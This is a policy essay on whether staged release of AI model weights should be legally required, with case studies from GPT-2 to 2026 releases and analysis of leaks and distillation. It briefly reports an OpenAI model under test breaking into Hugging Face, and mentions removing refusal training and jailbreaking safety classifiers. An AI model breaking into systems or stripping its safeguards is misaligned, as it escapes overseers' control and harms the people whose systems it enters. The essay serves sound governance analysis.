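# Making staged release of AI models a legal obligation

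## What staged release is and what a legal duty would add

Staged release means widening access to an AI model in steps, and waiting or gathering evidence between them. A developer might first let customers use the model over the internet, then let approved researchers study it closely, and only later, if at all, publish it for anyone to download. Developers have so far chosen these steps themselves, and no general statute requires fixed stages before publication.

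In that last step, the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

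### The gradient of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of the model-hosting company Hugging Face lists six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (through a web page or chat window), cloud-based or API access, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. More open release makes outside audit and research easier but misuse harder to control.

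The scale is awkward to use in a law because five of its levels are fixed degrees of access, while staged release is a move from one degree to another. Approving users is a separate choice, since a provider can vet people for a chat window as well as for a download. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) object in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a single line from closed to open may suggest that what users can do increases evenly along it. They ask instead which part of the model is on offer, what a user may do with it, and who the user is. A statute would need to answer all three questions. "Researcher access", for example, means little unless the text specifies which researchers qualify and whether they may retrain the model.

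Five levels matter most for control, because the provider's powers differ at each.

| Level of access | What the provider can monitor | What it can correct | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Requests and answers | The model and its filters, for all users at once | Any user's access, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training data, the customised model and its use | Unsafe data or models, by rejecting them | The customised model |
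| Researcher access to internals | Activity inside the controlled environment | The scope and tools of the study | The account, but not what the researcher learned |
| Gated download | Who applied, and little after that | Nothing directly; it can offer a new version | Future downloads only |
| Open weights | Public copies and reports of misuse | Nothing directly; it can offer a new version | Nothing that others have already copied |

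An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. Under its *safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. It can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and it can block a single end user, currently for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. If a customer organisation keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and usually gives it seven days before cutting off its access.

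Hosted fine-tuning lets users train the model further on their own examples without receiving the weights. Microsoft screens those examples for harmful content and stops the job if it finds too much. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between API access and publication because it allows worse misuse than an API alone, but the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, and its *Service Terms of Use* let it remove access to any of its models at any time. OpenAI is leaving the business and has announced that its remaining self-serve customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A statute that made hosted fine-tuning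 a compulsory stage would therefore force some developers to run a service they do not want to offer.

Outside researchers often need to see more than a model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access adds all of them, along with the ability to fine-tune the model. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed cloud interfaces that let approved researchers examine a model more closely without receiving a copy of it. Providers can also make accounts temporary and log every operation. Some information can still leak, because an evaluator can work out parts of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible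 next words.

Developers still decide how much outsiders can see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would work in a secure on-site environment under agreed scopes and disclosure periods. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API, and Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A law that made researcher access a stage of release would have to specify the depth and duration of that access. Otherwise, developers could comply by allowing a few days of queries.

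In a gated download, the provider vets each applicant before sending the weights, but the precaution ends once they are sent. Solaiman calls this unreliable as a technical barrier because the provider cannot see whether a recipient passes the file on, though it does create some obstacle. The usual example is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked from an approved group in 2023. For legal purposes, gated download belongs with publication, so a prudent drafter would require a model to pass the strictest test before its weights are released this way.

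### Two meanings of "staged release"

In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 by size, publishing the weights of four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest. Developers can also stage a release by access, making the same model available to progressively more people. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes a recent example. Z.AI gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened it to wider API use, and released the weights only after safety evaluations were complete.

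Staging by size and staging by access produce evidence with different weaknesses. With staging by size, people study a small model and must guess how the larger one will behave, so they miss any ability that appears only in the larger one. Staging by access lets them study the model itself, but under filters and monitoring that end when the weights are published, and an attacker can wait until then. A duty aimed at the publication of weights has to mean staging by access, because staging by size starts by publishing the weights of a small model.

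Releasing a model in stages does not guarantee enough time between them to study its effects. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. That is formally a staged release, but Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social and technical effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

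### Why publication is final, and what it gives in return

A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision, because other people will have copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that a developer and the main download sites can stop distributing a model but cannot reach copies that people already hold and can share directly. A corrected version likewise helps only users who choose to install it.

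Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish a model from the system around it, which may include content filters and usage logs. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system. The model's own training to refuse harmful requests remains, but Tse and colleagues report that a user can undo it with a small number of harmful training examples. One skilled team can do this and share the altered model, which people with no special skill can then use.

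A developer that withdraws hosted access cannot fully reverse the release, because users keep the answers they received and could have trained smaller models on them, a technique OpenAI's own fine-tuning guide describes. And not everyone can run a published model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimate that running even a compressed version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model takes at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000. That cost slows the spread of a dangerous model among poorer users, but the developer still cannot recall the model from a state agency or a well-funded criminal group.

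Open weights also have many benefits, which come from the same loss of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records inside the building. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves. Customers do not depend on one supplier, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open weights distribute power and reduce single points of failure. A downloaded model also stays as it was, which helps researchers repeat experiments. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after which outside researchers will struggle to repeat experiments on it.

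Safety research has drawn on open weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers had to study weights directly to learn how shallow refusal training is and that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can remove it. Kapoor and colleagues observe, however, that weights alone are not enough to study how bias enters a model, which also requires the training data.

Compulsory staging would delay these benefits, some more than others. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, judged publishing a model generally riskier than giving access through an API and looked for other ways to achieve the aims of openness. Thinking Machines believes that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits. That is plausible for a firm building a product, but hosted fine-tuning does not serve the hospital, which needs the model on its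 own premises, or anyone who wants assurance that a provider cannot switch the model off.

### The parts of a legal duty

A statute with penalties has to be more precise than a voluntary policy, because developers must be able to tell whether they have broken the law. It would need to specify which models it covers, what the release stages are, who decides when a model moves to the next stage and by what criteria, and what happens to a developer that skips a stage.

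*Coverage.* Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available, to avoid burdening everyone else. They would judge a model by what a capable user could get it to do after removing its safeguards. They also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not measured marginal risk properly. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this finding is weak evidence about present danger, but the test they proposed is still useful for deciding which models a law should cover. Without such a test, a statute would hold back models that add nothing to what people can already download.

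Tse and colleagues list four alternatives for medium-risk models: staged release, access for vetted researchers, gated access for particular uses, and API hosting while evaluation continues. To create a legal duty, lawmakers would have to choose among these and put them in order. An order that suits a model good at finding software flaws, because it gives defenders time to make repairs, may be pointless for a model that produces fake images.

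In the schemes of Solaiman, Shevlane, and Seger and colleagues, the developer decides how to release a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead has regulators administer the tiers. Kembery and colleagues argue that companies should first publish their criteria for widening access, narrowing it again and refusing release, and that governments should later consider writing good practice into law.

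A stage boundary is the rule that separates one level of access from the next. It can be a fixed delay, which must pass whatever tests show, or an evidence gate, which opens only when the developer has produced specified evidence and someone has accepted it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that release should depend on demonstrated safety, and Thinking Machines likewise rejects any sequence that ends in publication automatically. But Thinking Machines leaves open what evidence should suffice, how to treat uncertainty and what should halt progress. Settling those questions would be the hardest part of drafting the statute. The statute would also need to specify whether a model advances by default when an agency never answers, since without a default a slow agency could block it indefinitely.

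A legal duty would add a penalty for skipping a stage, but Solaiman notes that nobody can enforce responsible release without first defining it. A regulator can order a company to restore a skipped stage while the model is still on the company's servers. After publication, the regulator can punish the company but cannot restore the stage, so either the penalty must be heavy enough to deter companies or the regulator needs the power to act before publication.

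### One model under four rules

Suppose a company finishes a model called Larch, which finds flaws in software about as well as the best closed models, and wants to publish its weights on 1 March.

Under a staging duty, the company cannot publish the weights that day, but it can sell monitored API access immediately. It then opens Larch to vetted network defenders, who use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It releases the weights last, when the law allows. That could be after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, or, under an evidence gate, once a copy without safeguards passes agreed tests.

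Under a release licence, a company needs an agency's permission to publish a model. The agency could approve publication without any earlier stages, or refuse permanently. A staged-release law would in effect require a licence too if an agency had to accept the company's evidence before the final stage. It would not if the company certified its own evidence and an auditor checked it later.

A notice requirement is less demanding. The company sends its test results to the agency 30 days before release and can publish Larch on 1 March even if the agency objects, unless another law lets the agency intervene. The wait resembles a fixed delay, but nobody outside the company has to have used Larch during it, so network defenders may not have repaired anything.

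If the law relies on liability after harm, the company publishes on 1 March and pays only if a court later holds it responsible. Suppose criminals use an altered copy of Larch to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would probably have to show that the attackers used Larch and could not have done as much damage without it. Tse and colleagues note that developers themselves cannot trace misuse of published weights to its source, and victims will rarely be able to either. Fear of a lawsuit may still make the company careful, and a developer whose model harms nobody pays no damages and can publish without delay. Breach of a staging duty is much easier to prove, because the regulator need only show that the company published before completing a stage. The regulator could fine the company on 2 March, before anyone was harmed, though Larch would stay public.

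## What voluntary staged releases have shown, 2019 to 2026

The voluntary staged releases since 2019 are the closest thing to a trial of a legal duty to stage releases. The important facts about each one are how long the restricted stage lasted, what people studied during it, and whether the results changed the developer's next decision. The last matters most for a statute that makes wider release conditional on evidence, because that condition is pointless if no finding can prevent the release.

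| Model | First step | Widest release that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019: weights of the smallest version | 5 November 2019: weights of the largest version | 264 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 24 February 2023: weights for approved researchers | 18 July 2023: weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone | 144 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026: hosted access for about 50 organisations | 9 June 2026: public hosted access to a filtered successor, Claude Fable 5 | 63 |
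| Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines) | 15 July 2026: preview | 30 July 2026: weights | 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October 2026: launch without public weights | 4 November 2026: weights | 12 |

### GPT-2: four sizes over nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold this version and publish one less than a tenth of the size, for fear that people would use the larger model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own copies, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss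 the problem. It said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019 and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November (Synced, 2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

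OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by access as well as by size. From May, it shared the two largest versions with outside partners before publishing them. By August, four research partners were working on the full model while OpenAI was deciding whether to release it. Cornell University studied how easily generated news convinces readers, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon tested for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software can still recognise the text after someone has retrained the model.

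The Cornell work had the clearest influence on OpenAI's decisions. In one early experiment, a person picked out the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, and 72% of a group of readers judged them credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious. Cornell later asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2 out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

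That reasoning is flawed because OpenAI compared the full model with the 774-million version, which it had itself published in August. The increase over the 355-million version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A statute could easily repeat this flaw, because a developer that releases a series of models can make each increase look small by using the previous model as the baseline. A law that relies on marginal risk should therefore specify whether a developer's own earlier releases count as already available.

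The detection results did not delay GPT-2's publication. In August, OpenAI thought that a useful detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, while existing ones were right in the low to mid 90s. The standard is so high because most text is genuine. If 1 in 100 news articles is machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly, then among 10,000 articles it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 495 genuine ones, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% it would wrongly flag about ten. By November, OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. The company said this was not accurate enough for use on its own, but published both the model and the detector. GPT-2 would have failed a legal evidence gate set at OpenAI's August standard.

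The Middlebury researchers retrained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that each could produce propaganda for its ideology. This proved that misuse was possible, but did not measure how much it would help a real group, which could already write its own propaganda. OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions it had released and found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. That is mildly reassuring at best, because OpenAI could not observe what people did with downloaded weights and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

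Other developers also affected the timetable. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some organisations copied its caution: Hugging Face declined to release a large conversational model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their news generator, GROVER. But by November others had published language models larger than GPT-2, so continuing to withhold the largest version can have offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

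OpenAI had said in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change its plans. It had also listed the factors behind its decision in May, including ease of use, the likelihood of replication and demand for beneficial uses. Evidence informed OpenAI's judgement, but the company never said how much of any factor would stop the next release, so nobody outside it could have predicted the decision from the evidence.

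Critics at the time disagreed about whether withholding the model helped anyone. Hugh Zhang's article *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that society had coped with Photoshop because everybody knew what it could do, and that wide release would teach people to distrust generated text in the same way. A reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media. Neither side had data, and the next nine months produced little. OpenAI's partners measured whether readers believed the text, but none of the published results shows whether the public became harder to fool.

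Developers may favor friendly partners when they choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that outside auditors might seem to risk losing that access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral board choose who gets it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI pressured its partners. But a legal duty to stage releases would give developers a stronger reason to pick friendly partners, since a poor result could then delay a product.

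GPT-2 did not make staged publication the norm. Solaiman, the first-named author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later plotted how developers released language models between 2018 and 2022. Closed and limited access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful models. Smaller groups founded on openness, such as EleutherAI, kept publishing weights in full. GPT-2 did not necessarily cause the change, since large companies also had commercial reasons to keep valuable models to themselves.

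### LLaMA: one gate and no second stage

In February 2023, Meta released all four sizes of LLaMA at once, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but only to applicants it approved. OpenAI had instead limited which weights it released to everyone. Meta considered applications case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and its licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted people without large computing budgets to be able to study problems such as bias and false statements.

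Meta gave vetted applicants the weights themselves, so the application form was the only real barrier. Meta did not say how long this stage would last or what would end it. The weights leaked about a week after the announcement, so the following months provide little evidence of how gated download works without a leak.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2, a newly trained successor to LLaMA. Almost anyone could download it after accepting a licence that permitted most commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Meta explained the change by citing more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model and the general benefits of openness. Its safety evidence came from new tests in which staff and outsiders tried to provoke harmful answers from Llama 2. In its announcement, Meta did not say whether anything approved researchers had learned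 from LLaMA affected the decision.

Meta released smaller and larger versions of Llama 2 but held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it sufficiently. That decision resembled an evidence gate more closely than the LLaMA application process did, because Meta withheld the model while a specific piece of work was unfinished.

### Mythos Preview: early access for defenders

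Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose programming ability makes it very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic feared that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely in 2026, and gave it to selected defenders instead of the public. Of the five releases, this one comes closest to what a staging law might try to achieve, because those with early access had specific defensive work to do before others gained similar abilities.

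Anthropic's programme page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them used the model through hosted access. Anthropic offered members free use of the model worth as much as $100 million, and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

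The partners quickly found more than ten thousand serious flaws (those of high or critical severity), according to a 22 May update from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

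Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as serious. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of these. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic said few flaws had been fixed because many reports were recent and maintainers had more work than they could handle, and that some fixes had probably gone unannounced.

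Software companies conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder makes it public. Glasswing launched 63 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. A maintainer who received a report on the programme's first day would have had almost four weeks left under the convention at that release. A repair also protects only those who install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. A legal stage meant to protect users should last long enough for maintainers to write repairs and for users to install them.

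Anthropic made wider release conditional on having safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing the model, not on repairs. On 22 May it wrote that no company had such safeguards. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it again wrote that it had yet to develop them. It also added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Many of the new members supply power, water or healthcare. One week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough.

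Those safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them in a paid competition without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the protections. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards finding one in a brief test. Anthropic may have finished its work during that week in June, but outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 had met the condition or Anthropic had relaxed it, because neither of the company's earlier statements had specified what result would be good enough.

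Anthropic did shape the release around what it had learned about the model's abilities. It set the classifiers to be cautious, though on average they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also reserved Claude Mythos 5, a version without the cybersecurity filters, for the vetted defenders in Glasswing. Within days, a US government directive interrupted access to both versions.

A developer of open-weight models could not end a restricted stage on the same condition, because its classifiers would not come with the downloaded weights. It would need some other reason to think publication had become safer, such as proof that defenders had repaired the worst flaws. The record on repairs so far is poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November. Of 37,966 reported findings, Anthropic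 had marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in early September.

VulnCheck, a security vendor, had doubted Anthropic's claims from the start, and 217 certainly undercounts the flaws repaired through Glasswing. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. The ledger covers Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, whereas Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox during its own tests of the model. The trend is harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Finding more flaws does not help defenders much if volunteers have to spend their time on false alarms.

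Glasswing also reached only a small share of the defenders who needed it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, but only about 200 had joined by the time Fable 5 came out. The large companies among them could repair their own products during the head start, whereas a small hospital depended on its suppliers for repairs. A statute could require developers to admit more defenders, but each additional user increases the risk of account theft or misuse of the model.

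### Inkling-Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro: waits of about two weeks

The other two releases of 2026 were both much faster, and both ended with public weights. Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported that the company was previewing a smaller version and would publish its weights after testing. The company published them 15 days later, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

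The larger model came out first, the reverse of OpenAI's order for GPT-2. With Inkling already public, the smaller model was unlikely to give anyone a new dangerous ability, although more people may be able to run a lighter model. The company concluded from its tests that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The wait gave Thinking Machines time to finish those tests. It was too short for defenders to do much with the model, but they had no particular need to if Thinking Machines was right about the risk.

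Thinking Machines has since recommended a longer sequence, in which limited API access widens to monitored public access before any release of weights. It did not use that sequence for Inkling, whose weights and hosted fine-tuning became available on the same day. The company said that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so it mainly considered whether publication would add to existing risks. This approach sensibly avoids pointless delay, but it means the company has yet to try its proposal on a model for which the stages would matter.

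Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It published the weights 12 days later, on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The gap was almost the same for Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot's main precaution was to remove material about cyberattacks from the training data before launch.

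The twelve days between Kimi's launch and the release of its weights were less than the two weeks that maintainers took, on average, to fix a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. A similar flaw found with Kimi on launch day would probably still have been unfixed when the weights came out. The gap may have been long enough to notice a gross failure and cancel the release of the weights, but it was too short to find and fix flaws in much software.

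### What these cases cannot settle

The five cases show that developers can run staged releases and that outsiders can learn useful things during them. They do not show whether staging prevented any harm. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2, but this could mean that the delay worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that misuse went unnoticed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a similar model released without delay, and they have none.

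VulnCheck's figures on attacks have the same problem. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful early access would also produce a low number, because defenders would fix the flaws before attackers could use them.

Developers also decided which models to stage and how. Anthropic restricted a model it considered dangerous, while Thinking Machines published one it considered ordinary, so any difference in what happened afterwards would reflect the models more than the staging. Both the caution and the timing may also have had commercial motives. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likened Anthropic's launch to OpenAI's early strategy of promoting safety worries while withholding a model. A restricted release can both protect people and attract publicity, but a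 developer that benefits from the attention has a reason to exaggerate its model's danger.

No developer in these five cases reported cancelling a stage because of evidence from the previous one. Anthropic came closest by restricting the unfiltered version to vetted users. Perhaps the findings were never bad enough to justify stopping, or perhaps companies that had already announced a wider release were reluctant to abandon it. The cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

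A government could gather better evidence by assigning different waiting periods to similar models and comparing how many flaws defenders repaired during each, but it would have only a handful of leading models a year to compare. It would also need to include developers that would rather publish at once, because a legal duty would change their behaviour most, and every developer in the table chose some form of delay voluntarily.

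## How leaks and independent copies cut stages short

A restricted stage protects people only while nobody outside it has the weights or an equally capable model. It can fail because someone the developer trusted shares the weights, because an outsider steals them, or because other people build a comparable model. The cause matters for the law because a developer can do a lot to prevent leaks but very little to stop competitors from training a comparable model.

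### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In August 2022 Stability AI was testing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service. More than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company also began giving the weights to approved researchers and promised a public release soon. The researchers' licence forbade them to pass on the weights without explicit consent. Rombach and Esser (2022) replaced that licence in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*.

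The weights leaked anyway, 12 days after the hosted release according to Solaiman, though the exact date is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the misuse that followed to 17 August, when users of the message board 4chan made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) dates the official release to 22 August, so the weights probably leaked at least five days early. Stability AI's chief executive called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to a filter that came with the software, but Mind Matters (2022) notes that users could switch it off.

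The leak probably did little lasting damage, because the same people could have downloaded the model legally a few days later and switched off the same filter.

LLaMA's leak mattered more because Meta had announced no date for a public release. On Friday 3 March 2023, a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its page for the model. In *Loose Lips*, Al-Sibai concluded that the source was most likely a person with approved access.

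A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no approved access, while anyone malicious who looked for the model could get it. A statute could produce the same result if it kept a stage in force after a leak, since only law-abiding users would keep waiting for access.

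OpenAI had been more careful with GPT-2. It gave each of its four research partners the model under a legal agreement, access to a secure interface for sampling the model's text, or both. Under the agreement, which *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* summarises, partners could not give the model to anyone else, had to report on their work every four weeks, and faced unlimited liability, while OpenAI's liability was tightly limited. OpenAI warned that each additional partner made a premature release through a leak or a hack more likely. None of the four is known to have leaked the model.

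### Theft

A limited search of news reports found no publicly confirmed leak or theft of a leading developer's unreleased weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak reassurance, because a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it.

Employees can be a risk even when a developer has given no outsider access. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model being tested broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The break-in is not known to have exposed unreleased weights, but if a law let developers store restricted weights with an outside host,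 that host would need to be as secure as the developer.

### Independent copies and imitation

Outsiders can also end a stage by training their own version of the model. In June 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had done so. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written under the name ConnorJL, he said the project had taken about 200 hours and cost him only €600 to €800 because Google had donated the computing power for training. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After talking to other researchers, he decided against it.

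Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, made the opposite choice that August. With colleagues, they published the weights of a copy with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the version OpenAI was withholding. Neither student had worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, they valued the computing, also donated by Google, at about $50,000 and reported that their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets. They argued that withholding GPT-2 could work only if it were difficult to copy, and that defenders needed such models to detect generated text.

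Because of the Brown students' copy, OpenAI's restriction kept a full-size model from the public for about six months rather than nearly nine. Several of the groups that OpenAI knew had replicated GPT-2 must have chosen not to publish. A legal duty on OpenAI alone would not have bound the Brown students. A regulator would also have found it hard to predict when a copy would appear, since OpenAI itself could rarely find out how far other groups had got, according to its paper *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

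Training a copy of a leading model today would cost far more than $50,000, but a developer can avoid some of that work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often use it legitimately on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, so a simple limit on each customer's use might have caught very little.

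In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation campaigns. The agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had spread their requests across many accounts, cloud services and resellers to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. If the allegation is true, Fable 5, whose weights were never meant to be public, helped to produce the open-weight model Kimi K3 within seven weeks of Fable 5's public release.

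The allegation is in dispute. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The number of queries is also weak evidence of how much ability the imitators gained, because Moonshot's own research contributed to its models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, Axios reported. Even so, a statute should not assume that a model's abilities can't be copied through a public API.

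### Which stages are exposed

| Stage | An approved person shares the weights | An outsider steals the weights | Others build a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff only | Staff could | From the developer | By independent training |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Staff could | From the developer | By independent training, or by imitation through a vetted account |
| Public hosted access | Staff could | From the developer | By independent training, or by imitation through thousands of accounts |
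| Gated download | Staff or any recipient could | From the developer or any recipient | By independent training, or by imitation the developer cannot monitor |

Gated download is the most exposed stage in every column, and its risk grows with the number of recipients. Suppose a developer sends weights to 200 researchers, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them before the stage ends. Each researcher then has a 99.5% chance of keeping them private. If the researchers' chances are independent, the chance that all 200 do so is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

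1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

If each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak among four recipients, as for GPT-2, would be about 2%. To keep the risk below 10% with 200 recipients, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.05%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often approved researchers leak weights.

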